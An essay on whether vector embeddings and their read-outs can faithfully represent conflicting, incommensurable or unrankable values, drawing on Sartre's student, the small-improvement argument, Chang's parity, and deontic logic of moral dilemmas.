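# Can vector embeddings faithfully represent moral conflict and incommensurable values?

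## What is an embedding of values, and what would make it faithful?

An embedding is a learned assignment of a vector, or list of numbers, to each item in a collection, so that geometric relations between the vectors represent relations between the items. The items can be words, films, people or moral situations. Search engines rely on embeddings because computers can compare lists of numbers quickly but cannot compare meanings directly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also turn text into vectors and compute on them to produce an answer.

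AI systems also represent values as vectors. Developers train the systems on human judgements about which answers are better, and the systems act on whatever their vectors capture of those judgements. *Value Entanglement* (2026) located directions for moral, grammatical and economic value inside several language models, and positions along the moral direction tracked average human ratings of 464 scenarios. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found separate, partly overlapping directions for care, fairness, loyalty and three other moral categories. But many philosophers hold that some values share no common measure, and that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. Whether vectors can represent this structure depends on where their numbers come from and how a system uses them.

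### How training produces the vectors

Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, describe a typical text model, built at Google. The network reads a text, computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), averages those vectors, and converts the average into a final list of 768 numbers. At the start of training these numbers are of little use for comparing texts. Training improves them by means of examples: a text $s$, a partner $s^+$ that belongs with it, and a stranger $s^-$ that does not. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the quantity to minimise in its simplest form:

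$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)}}{e^{\cos(s,\,s^+)} + e^{\cos(s,\,s^-)}}$$

If the text has similarity 0.2 to its partner and 0.6 to the stranger, the loss is about 0.91. If training moves the vectors until the similarities are 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.40. Repeated over many examples, this training pulls partners together and pushes strangers apart. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls this method the dominant recipe behind modern sentence embeddings.

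The training pairs determine what closeness in an embedding space means. EmbeddingGemma's early training used billions of web-page titles paired with the text beneath them, which teaches a model mostly about subject matter. So two newspaper columns on opposite sides of the euthanasia debate would probably be close together in the space.

A different family of methods starts from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of head, relation and tail, such as (honesty, conflicts with, kindness). *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, introduced one such method, TransE, in 2013. TransE gives every entity and every relation its own vector, starting from random values. The aim is for the head's vector plus the relation's vector to land close to the tail's vector whenever a triple is true. At each step, the algorithm takes a true triple,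 corrupts it by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity, and adjusts the vectors to make the true triple fit better than the corrupted one by a set margin. On a sample of the Freebase database with 14,951 entities, using 50 numbers per entity, TransE ranked the correct missing entity among the top ten candidates 47% of the time.

An embedding with too few dimensions can misrepresent its subject, even with perfect data and more training. Suppose a table records which documents answer which queries, and an embedding represents each query and document as a list of numbers, called a vector. It scores each pair by the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) explains that each such table requires a minimum number of dimensions. With fewer, no choice of vectors ranks every relevant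 document ahead of the irrelevant ones for every query.

### Vectors and read-outs

Training produces a table of vectors, or a network that produces vectors on demand. Getting a verdict from the vectors requires a further function, the read-out, which may return a distance, a score, a ranking or a choice. Researchers treat the vectors and the read-out as separate parts. For instance, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) varies the model that makes the vectors (nineteen of them) independently of the metric that compares them, to find out when another metric beats cosine.

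Separating the vectors from the read-out matters for moral questions because the two lose information in different ways. If two items have the same vector, every read-out returns the same result for both. If their vectors differ but one read-out ignores the difference, another may still recover it. The complaint that "embeddings flatten values" could refer to either problem, and the two need different fixes.

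*Value Entanglement* reports high correlations between average human ratings and the single number obtained by projecting each scenario onto one direction. A scenario that everyone finds mildly wrong can have the same average rating as one that divides people evenly, so these correlations don't show whether the model's vectors contain any information about conflict.

### Sartre's student

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a pupil who asked him whether to join the Free French Forces in England or stay with his mother. The pupil wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived alone with the pupil, her only consolation. Staying would certainly help one person, while leaving would serve a far larger cause but perhaps to no effect, since he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish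 camp or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre says he was hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of personal devotion and one of wider scope but more debatable validity.

The student proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre replied that the student could not measure the feeling in advance, because he could establish that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. This raises a difficulty for any method that infers the weight of a value from people's choices. Such a method would assign devotion a high weight if he stayed and a low one if he left, but either weight would exist only after he had chosen, too late to guide him.

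Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, offers an explanation of why nothing settles the case. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin made two claims that are easily confused. The first is that good ends can be incompatible, as public and private loyalties sometimes are. The second is that not all ends are commensurable, meaning that they cannot all be measured on a common scale. Incompatible ends can still be compared numerically. A family that cannot afford both a car and a larger flat may still know exactly what each is worth to it. Values are hard to represent with numbers if they lack a common scale. Berlin wrote that to suppose all values can be graded on one scale is to treat moral decision as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". A monist can answer that loyalty, liberty and other values all matter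 for what they contribute to human good, which would supply the scale. Berlin argues against this from the ordinary experience of choosing, but he does not prove it wrong, and the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page describes the lecture as the most contested of his texts.

In machine learning, scalarisation combines several values into one number, usually by a weighted sum. As a crude example, suppose a man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the resistance to an invader. If each option is scored first for devotion and then for resistance, staying might be (9, 2) and joining (2, 9). With equal weights, both total 11. If devotion counts double, staying wins by 20 to 13, and if resistance counts double, joining wins by the same margin. The vectors stay the same, so the weights decide the outcome. *The Specification Trap* (2025) calls this procedure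 an arbitrary suppression of incommensurability, because there is no right weighting to know. That follows if pluralism is true, but if monism is true, the right weights exist and the designers only have to find them.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) reports a related criticism from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that current AI design makes no room for hard choices and that a machine facing one should stop and wait for human input. The paper objects that Chang does not specify which sort of AI she means. The objection seems fair, since a chatbot can lay out both of the student's claims in prose, while a self-driving car has to do one thing.

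### Conflict, unrankable options and dilemmas

The student's case combines several difficulties that can occur separately. Two values conflict when they favour different options and the agent cannot take both. Such a conflict can be easy to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes Plato's example of a borrowed weapon whose owner asks for it back while out of his mind. Repaying what one owes conflicts with preventing harm, but preventing harm is plainly more important in this case.

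Two options are unrankable when neither is better and they are not equally good. This can happen even when no duty is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Philosophers disagree over whether such cases reflect ignorance, vagueness, real incomparability, or a fourth value relation besides better, worse and equal.

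A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. It is genuine only if nothing overrides either requirement. A dilemma can involve just one value. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard forces a mother to pick which of her two children will live, and the same value supports saving each child with equal strength. Sartre's student faces a conflict, but people dispute whether his options are unrankable or his situation is a genuine dilemma. Some readers think he is only uncertain about the consequences, and that he ought to go and fight if he could be sure of making a difference.

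It also matters whether a vector represents a value, an option or a whole situation. A knowledge graph can include values themselves, such as honesty and loyalty, as items. An option, such as staying with one's mother, carries several values in different amounts. A reward model, a network trained on human judgements to give each output one number for its quality, scores options in this sense. A text embedding of Sartre's story represents a whole situation, including its people, facts and available actions, as one list of numbers, none of which is set aside for either claim.

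A finding about one of these may not hold for another. If the mother needed her son only to post a letter before he left, joining would clearly be better than staying, but devotion and resistance would still lack a common measure. In *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) distinguish values that lack a common measure, such as liberty and equality, from options where neither seems at least as good as the other, such as studying law or philosophy.

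### Faithfulness as preserved structure

Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can stand for things that are not numbers, supplies a workable definition of faithfulness. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, takes a person who ranks a finite list of items without ties. Give the first item any positive number $r$. Give the second $r + 1/2$ if the person prefers it and $r/2$ if not. An item that falls between two others gets their average, and so on. The result is a function $f$ such that

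$$a \prec b \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(a) < f(b),$$

where $a \prec b$ means that the person prefers $b$. Both directions count. Read from left to right, the condition guarantees that every preference shows up in the numbers. Read from right to left, it guarantees that the numbers contain no preference the person lacks. An embedding with its read-out is faithful to a relation when it preserves that relation in both directions.

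A single number per item can faithfully represent only some relations. *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities* (Bennett and Miller, 2023) sets out the axioms that a quantity such as length must satisfy for a faithful numerical scale to exist. One of them, connectedness, requires that for any two items, one is at least as great as the other. Rods laid side by side satisfy this axiom, but staying and joining violate it if they can't be ranked.

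Bennett and Miller also warn against assuming that the thing measured has the same structure as the numbers used to measure it. An embedding makes that mistake easy, because it gives a distance and an angle between honesty and every other item, whether or not these correspond to anything moral.

Rizza adds that a code need not resemble what it encodes, provided someone can decode it. For example, a reader can find the positions of three islands in a string of 35 binary digits if they know to arrange it in five rows of seven. By this standard, almost any embedding would count as faithful, because a decoder could recover everything by memorising the answer for each vector. A useful test therefore has to include cases that weren't used to build the decoder.

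Four tests apply this to moral conflict. They depend on assumptions about values, since someone who denies that unrankable options exist will see no fault in an embedding that ranks everything.

A faithful embedding must keep conflicting values distinct. If training on facts about conflict moves honesty and kindness to the same point, no read-out can tell them apart. Some knowledge-graph methods fail this seemingly easy test, so it is worth checking. Passing it proves little, since random vectors also pass.

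A faithful embedding must distinguish unrankable options from equal ones, and unrankable options must stay unrankable when one of them improves slightly. If the student learns that his wait in the Spanish camp would be a week shorter, joining becomes slightly better than it was. Had joining and staying been equally good, joining would now be the better choice, but it is hard to believe that a week in a camp could settle the matter. In the crude numbers above, joining rises from (2, 9) to (2, 9.1). The equal-weight sum breaks the tie, 11.1 to 11. A read-out that counts an option as better only if it is at least as good on every coordinate, and better on one, gives no ranking before or after the improvement. It would still report two options with identical coordinates as equal. Whether the same vectors pass this test therefore depends on the read-out.

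A faithful embedding must keep a trace of the defeated claim after the verdict. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is still owed or rightly regretted after someone has acted as well as possible. They dispute whether the student should feel guilt or only regret, and whether such feelings prove that dilemmas are real. The test requires only that a defeated claim can leave something owed. The *Moral Dilemmas* entry cites W. D. Ross's view that someone who rightly breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the promisee. Suppose the student and a recruit with no family both join. A system that keeps only the verdict "join" cannot represent that the student still owes somebody something, such as a letter.

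Finally, an embedding must allow the same two values to conflict in one situation and not in another. Had the mother been able to travel to England with her son, he could have acted on both devotion and resistance. Ruth Marcus, whom the same entry quotes, counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them, so on her account conflicts arise from the circumstances. TransE gives each entity one fixed vector, so the distance between devotion and resistance is the same in every case. A read-out that uses only this distance must return the same degree of conflict whether or not the mother can travel. To pass, either the vectors must change with the situation or the read-out must take the situation as a further input.

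## What do philosophers mean when they say two options cannot be ranked?

Sartre's student could not decide between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and a week less in a Spanish camp on the way to join them would hardly have settled his choice. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about cases like this, in which neither option seems better and a small improvement to one does not make it seem better. They mostly agree that people judge this way but disagree about why. On at least one of their explanations, a single number per option could represent the whole ranking.

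### Values without a common unit

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls two items incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better", "worse" or "equally good" holds between them. The idea of incommensurability comes from geometry, where the Pythagoreans discovered that no unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so the two can be compared without a common unit.

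Chang makes the same point about justice and mercy. Nobody has a unit that measures both, but justice may still matter more than mercy for a secure and legitimate state, and less for godliness. Particular acts can be easier to compare than the values themselves. A state policy of proportionate punishment does more for a government's legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Incomparable options, however, cannot have a shared unit, because that unit would provide a way to compare them.

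Philosophers use "incommensurable" inconsistently. Raz uses it to mean "incomparable". Andersson and Herlitz call two options incommensurable when it is impossible to determine how they relate in the conventional terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends reserving the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences carry information.

Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that without a common unit of value, nobody can say that the intellectual satisfaction of a career in philosophy is 1.18 times as great as the financial security of a career in law. The size of the gap between two scores therefore doesn't measure any difference between the values, though the order of the scores could still be right. Scores of 1 and 2 rank two careers in the same order as scores of 1 and 1,000.

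### Better in what respect?

Chang argues that every comparison must be made in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. A full comparison has the form "X is better than Y with respect to V". "Cheese is better than chalk" leaves out V, which is presumably taste. Physical comparisons work the same way. A stick can be longer than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater.

The covering consideration has to apply to both items. Rotten eggs and the number nine can't be compared for tastiness, because a number cannot have a taste. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and does not count them as incomparable. The two can still be compared as things to think about, and the number nine is probably better in that respect.

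A covering consideration can be a list of items with no deeper value that unites them. "Goodness as a career", for example, might cover salary, interesting work, pleasant colleagues and time for family. So Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, can require a covering consideration for every comparison without assuming that a formula exists for combining the items.

For Sartre's student, staying is better if the covering consideration is devotion, and joining is better if it is resistance. He is stuck only when he asks which is better overall. A system that ranks joining above staying without specifying a covering consideration leaves out part of the judgement. If the people who supplied its training data had different considerations in mind, its ranking may not match what any of them meant.

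### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa published the first version of this argument in 1974, as a point about preferences. Raz later applied it to value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to moral requirements. In an example from Chang, someone tastes a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet and judges that neither tastes better. Whipped cream then makes the pie better than it was, but the pie with cream still does not seem better than the sorbet. Let A be the pie, A+ the pie with cream and B the sorbet, and let the covering consideration be taste throughout:

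1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally as good as B.

Step 4 relies on a rule of substitution. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. This rule holds for any score $u$ that assigns each option a single number, because if $u(A) = u(B)$ and $u(A^+) > u(A)$, then $u(A^+) > u(B)$, however small the improvement.

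The argument is valid, so someone who thinks that all options can be ranked has to reject a premise. The cream plainly improves the pie, so the false premise must be one of the two about the sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet are exactly equal, the pie with cream is better than the sorbet and premise 3 is false. If one of them is better than the other, premise 1 is false. A defender of complete ranking can hold that one of these premises is false without knowing which. The premises are still natural, and Chang cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do judge this way.

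Chang also gives a version that does not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. She compares a career in philosophy with a range of legal careers that differ only in salary, from one so badly paid that it is clearly worse than the philosophical career to one so well paid that it is clearly better. She assumes that one extra dollar can never turn a legal career that is worse than the philosophical one into one that is better. Then somewhere in the range there is a legal career that is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one. If those two were equally good, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A worse legal career and a better one would then differ by only a dollar, which contradicts the assumption. To resist this version, a defender of complete ranking has to accept that a dollar sometimes does make that difference,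 even when the careers compared are very different.

### Incomparability

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the options are incomparable. This explanation requires neither a new value relation nor hidden facts about which option is better. It also explains why people struggle to choose, since nothing determines how much one respect of comparison should count against another.

A rule from economics shows how this could happen. Many economists from the 1930s onwards held that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. They could still say that one outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Chang considers two outcomes for two people, with well-being of (10, 9) and (9, 10). Each person does better in a different outcome, so the rule makes the outcomes incomparable. The read-out that compared the student's options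 coordinate by coordinate applies the same rule to devotion and resistance instead of two people.

Chang objects that if the options in hard choices were incomparable, choosing between them would be neither rational nor irrational. People sometimes conclude, after careful thought, that they have most reason to take one career over another. If the careers are incomparable, it is unclear how that conclusion could be rational. Raz answers with a choice between a pear and a banana. Suppose they are incomparable and you want the pear. On his view, wanting the pear can make choosing it rational, even though your wanting it is not a reason that bears on how the two compare.

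Chang replies that if the desire matters to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison from the start, and adding it later counts it twice. If it does not matter, adding it changes the question. Her reply seems right about the pear. But the broader objection assumes that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, and an incomparabilist can deny that. Chang herself writes that arguments for this assumption are "thin on the ground".

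### Parity

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument too, but she denies that it establishes incomparability. The argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good", and she believes there is a fourth way for options to compare, which she calls being on a par. To show that people could overlook a value relation, Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". This person would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable in taste, when in fact they are equally good. People who recognise only three relations may be making a similar mistake.

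Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that some unrankable options are comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that the small-improvement argument shows they are not equally creative. Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, is comparable with Mozart because he is clearly less creative. Now suppose a series of sculptors runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Chang's principle is that when two items are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, some other relation must hold between them.

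In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes this relation in terms of the difference in value between two options. The difference can favour one option or neither, and its size can be zero or more than zero.

| Relation of A to B | Does the difference favour one side? | Is its size more than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | Yes |
| Worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

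The pie and the sorbet please in very different ways, so the difference in value between them is not zero, as it would be if they were equally good, but it favours neither. If they were incomparable, there would be no difference in value between them, zero or otherwise. Parity is also unlike equality in that it is not transitive. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. Equal scores cannot reproduce that pattern, because two things that score the same as a third must score the same as each other.

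The economists' rule shows a limit of the chaining argument. Under that rule, (10, 10) is better than (10, 9). Lowering the first number in (10, 10) by one gives (9, 10), which is incomparable with (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made comparable options incomparable, which Chang's principle rules out. She accepts the example and restricts her principle to cases in which the relevant respects can balance against one another. She thinks comparisons of careers and artists are usually like this. But Raz's defenders can reply that they doubt that such respects balance, so the restricted argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that devotion and resistance do not.

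In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) raises the different problem that the chaining argument may depend on the vagueness of "comparable". The argument has the same form as a sorites, the kind of reasoning in which removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet removing enough of them does. Chang replies that a man can be more or less bald, whereas two things are either comparable or not, which suggests that "comparable" is not vague. She does not treat this as decisive, and she argues separately that hard cases lack the marks of vagueness. Elson answers that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

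### Vagueness

John Broome argues that the hard cases are borderline cases of "better than", just as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald". On his view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the philosophical one. This would explain why no amount of thought settles the question, without adding a fourth relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good".

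Broome's argument concerns the edges of the range of hard cases. If the legal careers in the middle of the range are incomparable with the philosophical career, it is false that they are better and false that they are worse. As the salary rises, the legal careers eventually become better, but surely not at an exact dollar. So near the upper edge there should be careers for which it is false that they are worse, and neither true nor false that they are better. But under Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He compares this to a balance, where the slightest tilt means one object is heavier. The careers near the edge are therefore better, and the incomparable zone ends at an exact dollar. If that is unbelievable, the middle of the range must consist of borderline cases, in which it is neither false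 that the legal career is better nor false that it is worse.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample to Broome's collapsing principle. A sculptor is partway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue's original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so it must include some of the crown. By similar reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue does not include the whole crown. But it is absurd to conclude that the statue includes some but not all of the crown.

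Chang had already objected that the principle is plausible only for qualities that have units of measurement. The statue is a more serious problem for Broome, because weight has units and the principle still fails. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious. Without the principle, Broome has not shown that vagueness must be the explanation, though it could still be.

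Chang offers a test to show that hard comparisons are not just borderline cases of a vague term. Jack knows every relevant fact and has to sort statements into "true" and "false" piles. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, Jack may as well toss a coin to decide where "Herbert is bald" goes, and he and Jill have nothing to argue about if she puts it in the other pile. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they have a real dispute, and tossing a coin would not be an appropriate way to settle it. A coin toss seems even less appropriate for deciding whether keeping a promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness.

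Dorr and colleagues reply by applying the test to the word "good". A long series of careers could alternate between two professions, with each career hard to rank against the next, but the first clearly not good and the last clearly good. Somewhere along the series the careers become good, and where that happens is clearly vague. Yet a dispute about whether a career near that point is good seems no less real than a dispute about which of two careers is better. The reply is persuasive. Moral words can be vague even if their borderline cases shouldn't be settled by tossing a coin, so the test does not rule out vagueness.

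### A ranking that nobody knows

On the epistemic view, which Donald Regan defends, either one option in a hard case is better or the two are equally good, but people cannot tell which. Suppose that the true values of a legal and a philosophical career are 57 and 50, and that people comparing such different careers can be wrong by ten points either way. They could not say which career is better. A small rise in the philosopher's salary might lift that career to 50.1, which everyone would recognise as an improvement, but they still could not say whether it was better than law. They would accept every premise of the small-improvement argument, even though premise 1 is false. The view also fits the fact that hard cases typically involve very different options, which are difficult to compare anyway.

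Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and neither tastes better to you, it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of the coffee might fade before you reach the tea, so she uses two dresses hanging side by side instead.

A sceptic could accept this about tastes but insist that careers are different, so Chang describes a hiring committee that compares the written work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, argue about it, ask for opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is ahead. She thinks an epistemicist must explain why careful people would go wrong so regularly.

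People may compare similar things more precisely than different ones, which would explain why the committee can see that a new article improves Aye's record but can't detect a modest gap between Aye and Bea. Epistemicists have a harder time explaining what makes the hidden ranking true. If 57 and 50 are the right values for the two careers, something must make them right, and the epistemic view does not identify it.

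### Full comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend complete ranking from the logic of comparative words. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds plainly valid, but if the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The same inference sounds valid with other adjectives, including invented ones. Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation is that any two things to which a comparative applies are comparable in that respect.

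Their second argument starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose that, as in a small-improvement case, a legal career is unrankable against both a career as a clarinettist and the same musical career with $10 more in salary. If cases like this are common, we can link many of them into a chain that runs from a career that is not good to one that is, with each career unrankable against the next. Somewhere in that chain, a good career is next to one that is not good. By the principle, the good one is better, so the two can be ranked after all.

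An opponent could say that two unrankable options are always either both good or both not good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", so, as Dorr and colleagues point out, each unrankable pair would have to fit inside one of a series of narrow bands, for no evident reason.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility of incomparability. Comparing options coordinate by coordinate shows how the principle could fail. Suppose that an option counts as good if it scores at least 5 for both devotion and resistance. Then (5, 5) is good and (4, 9) is not, but neither is better, since each is ahead on one coordinate. Someone who thinks values work like this has a consistent reason to reject the principle, but must give up the claim, which Dorr and colleagues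 regard as obvious, that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

The three philosophers still have to explain why the small-improvement argument seems so convincing. They suggest that when people say neither option is better, they often mean that neither is definitely better, much as someone might say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. On this reading, at least one premise of the argument is false, although it is vague which. They add that people use "equal" loosely. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one more term of teaching would have broken the tie. These are good reasons to think that the word "better" obeys a complete ranking. They are weaker evidence that anything in the student's situation determines which option is better, and the appeal to vagueness allows for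 the answer to be unsettled.

### What each explanation requires of a representation

Suppose again that an embedding represents staying as (9, 2) and joining as (2, 9), where the first coordinate measures devotion. If Raz is right and the student's options are incomparable, a faithful read-out has to leave them unranked. Comparing them coordinate by coordinate does this, since each option is higher on one coordinate, but giving each option a single score always ranks or ties them. A read-out that allows unranked pairs can also represent a complete ranking, so a designer who uses one doesn't have to assume that all options can be ranked, as a single score requires.

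If Chang is right, the read-out would need a fourth answer, "on a par", besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", and would have to keep it separate from "no relation". A gap would look the same whether the options were on a par or incomparable, and she thinks the difference affects whether a choice between them can be rational. Models built from sets of permissible rankings are one way to make this distinction.

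If the hard cases are vague, the boundary between ranked and unranked options must be blurred. Suppose joining gradually becomes better for the student's mother, so that its devotion score rises from 2. The coordinate rule leaves joining and staying unranked when that score is 8.99, but ranks joining higher at exactly 9. This cut-off is as implausible as an exact dollar amount at which a legal career becomes better than a philosophical one, so a faithful read-out could not use it.

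On the epistemic view, a complete ranking exists, and for any finite list of options, giving each option a number can represent that ranking without loss. The same is true of full comparability, except that if it is vague which complete ranking is correct, a single scale will be more exact than the facts. If an exact but hidden ranking does exist, a read-out that left staying and joining unranked would misrepresent them, and the difficulty would be finding the right numbers.

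## What does a moral dilemma contain that a hard comparison does not?

Choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist can be hard even when nobody else has a claim on the choice. A moral dilemma involves such claims, and it can arise even when the comparison is easy. Suppose Maya has promised to drive her friend Ana to hospital on Friday morning and her friend Ben to a different hospital that afternoon. Ben's hospital then moves his appointment to the morning. The appointments matter equally, Maya is equally close to both friends, and nobody else can drive. She can easily compare her options, because they are equally good, but she cannot keep both promises.

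### Equal options and conflicting duties

Philosophers call such cases symmetrical, because a single rule generates both requirements. Sophie's choice is the best-known example, and the guard makes it worse by telling her that both children will die if she refuses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ranking moral rules by importance cannot settle such a case, because a rule cannot override itself.

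An embedding that placed options by their value would put "drive Ana" and "drive Ben" at the same point, as it would two identical jars of jam. The distance would be zero both for a choice that doesn't matter and for the worst choice of Sophie's life. Giving each friend a separate coordinate would move Maya's options apart, to (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the same pair of vectors would represent the options of a donor who can afford to help only one of two equally good charities, and few people think he does wrong by picking one. Maya's case differs because she made a promise to each friend, which the vectors don't represent.

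Improving one option slightly also shows that value and duty are different. Maya's two options are equally good, so driving Ana would become the better one if Ana's hospital were a little closer, but Maya would still have a duty to keep her promise to give Ben a lift.

Some philosophers have nonetheless tried to derive dilemmas from incomparable values. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes Thomas Nagel's argument that dilemmas can arise because some conflicts between sources of value have no resolution. The argument also needs the premise that morality requires each option. Without that premise, the agent may be free to take either, like the person choosing between law and the clarinet.

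A common scale would not be enough to rule out dilemmas either. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that morality needs one ultimate standard to serve as "umpire" between its principles. Applying that standard to Ana and Ben would produce a tie. Mill's utilitarianism avoids a dilemma here only because it adds a rule for ties, that any of the best available actions is permissible.

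### How two duties produce a contradiction

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes $OA$ for "the agent ought to do A". Let A be driving Ana and B driving Ben, and let $\Diamond$ mean that the agent can do something. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out an argument that runs as follows for Maya:

1. $OA$. She ought to drive Ana.
2. $OB$. She ought to drive Ben.
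3. $\neg\Diamond(A \land B)$. She cannot do both.
4. $(OA \land OB) \rightarrow O(A \land B)$. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both.
5. $O(A \land B)$. So she ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. $O(A \land B) \rightarrow \Diamond(A \land B)$. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
7. $\neg O(A \land B)$. So it is not the case that she ought to do both (from 3 and 6).

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, but the first three lines, which describe the dilemma, are consistent on their own. Even "she ought to drive Ana" and "she ought not to drive Ana" do not formally contradict each other, just as "she can leave the room" does not contradict "she can stay in it". The contradiction depends on line 4, which philosophers call the agglomeration principle, and line 6, an instance of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Fives (2024) explains that the second principle excludes conflicts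 only when combined with the first. Maya can drive Ana and she can drive Ben, so she can fulfil either duty, and only the combined duty to drive both is impossible.

### Which principle to give up

Bernard Williams rejected the principle of agglomeration in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. He thought that people aware of a conflict believe they ought to do each of two things, but do not believe they ought to do both. Bas van Fraassen also rejected the principle.

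Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, objects that ordinary reasoning depends on agglomeration, and borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty. The law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. Concluding that he ought to perform alternative service requires combining these two duties. Beirlaen therefore combines duties only when the agent can fulfil them together. Under this rule, Maya ought to drive both friends until Ben's hospital moves his appointment. Afterwards she still ought to drive each friend, but it no longer follows that she ought to drive both.

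The restricted rule can still give the wrong result. Many deontic logics also hold that if people ought to do something, they ought to do whatever it guarantees. Driving Ana guarantees that Maya either drives Ana or wears a hat, so she ought to do one or the other. She can do that while driving Ben, so the restricted rule allows her to combine this duty with her duty to drive Ben. But driving Ben rules out driving Ana, so the conflict gives Maya a duty to wear a hat. Beirlaen suggests that treating conflicts as practical, rather than logical, may avoid difficulties with restricted rules. Limiting duties to what an action guarantees by logic alone would help here, because a hospital timetable, rather than logic, stops Maya from driving both friends.

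Van Fraassen and Horty avoid the problem by combining only the original requirements, not consequences derived from them. Van Fraassen began with a set of commands in force. Horty developed the idea with nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can undo an earlier conclusion. They sort the requirements into the largest groups the agent can satisfy together. Smith's two requirements fit into one group, which implies that he ought to perform alternative service. Maya's requirements form two groups, one for each friend, and neither group implies anything about hats.

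Horty considers two ways to derive obligations from these groups. If an obligation is whatever follows from at least one group, Maya has an obligation to drive Ana and another to drive Ben, but no obligation to drive both. If it must follow from every group, her only obligation is to drive one or the other. So people who believe in dilemmas and people who deny them could start from the same stored claims and differ only in how they derive obligations from them.

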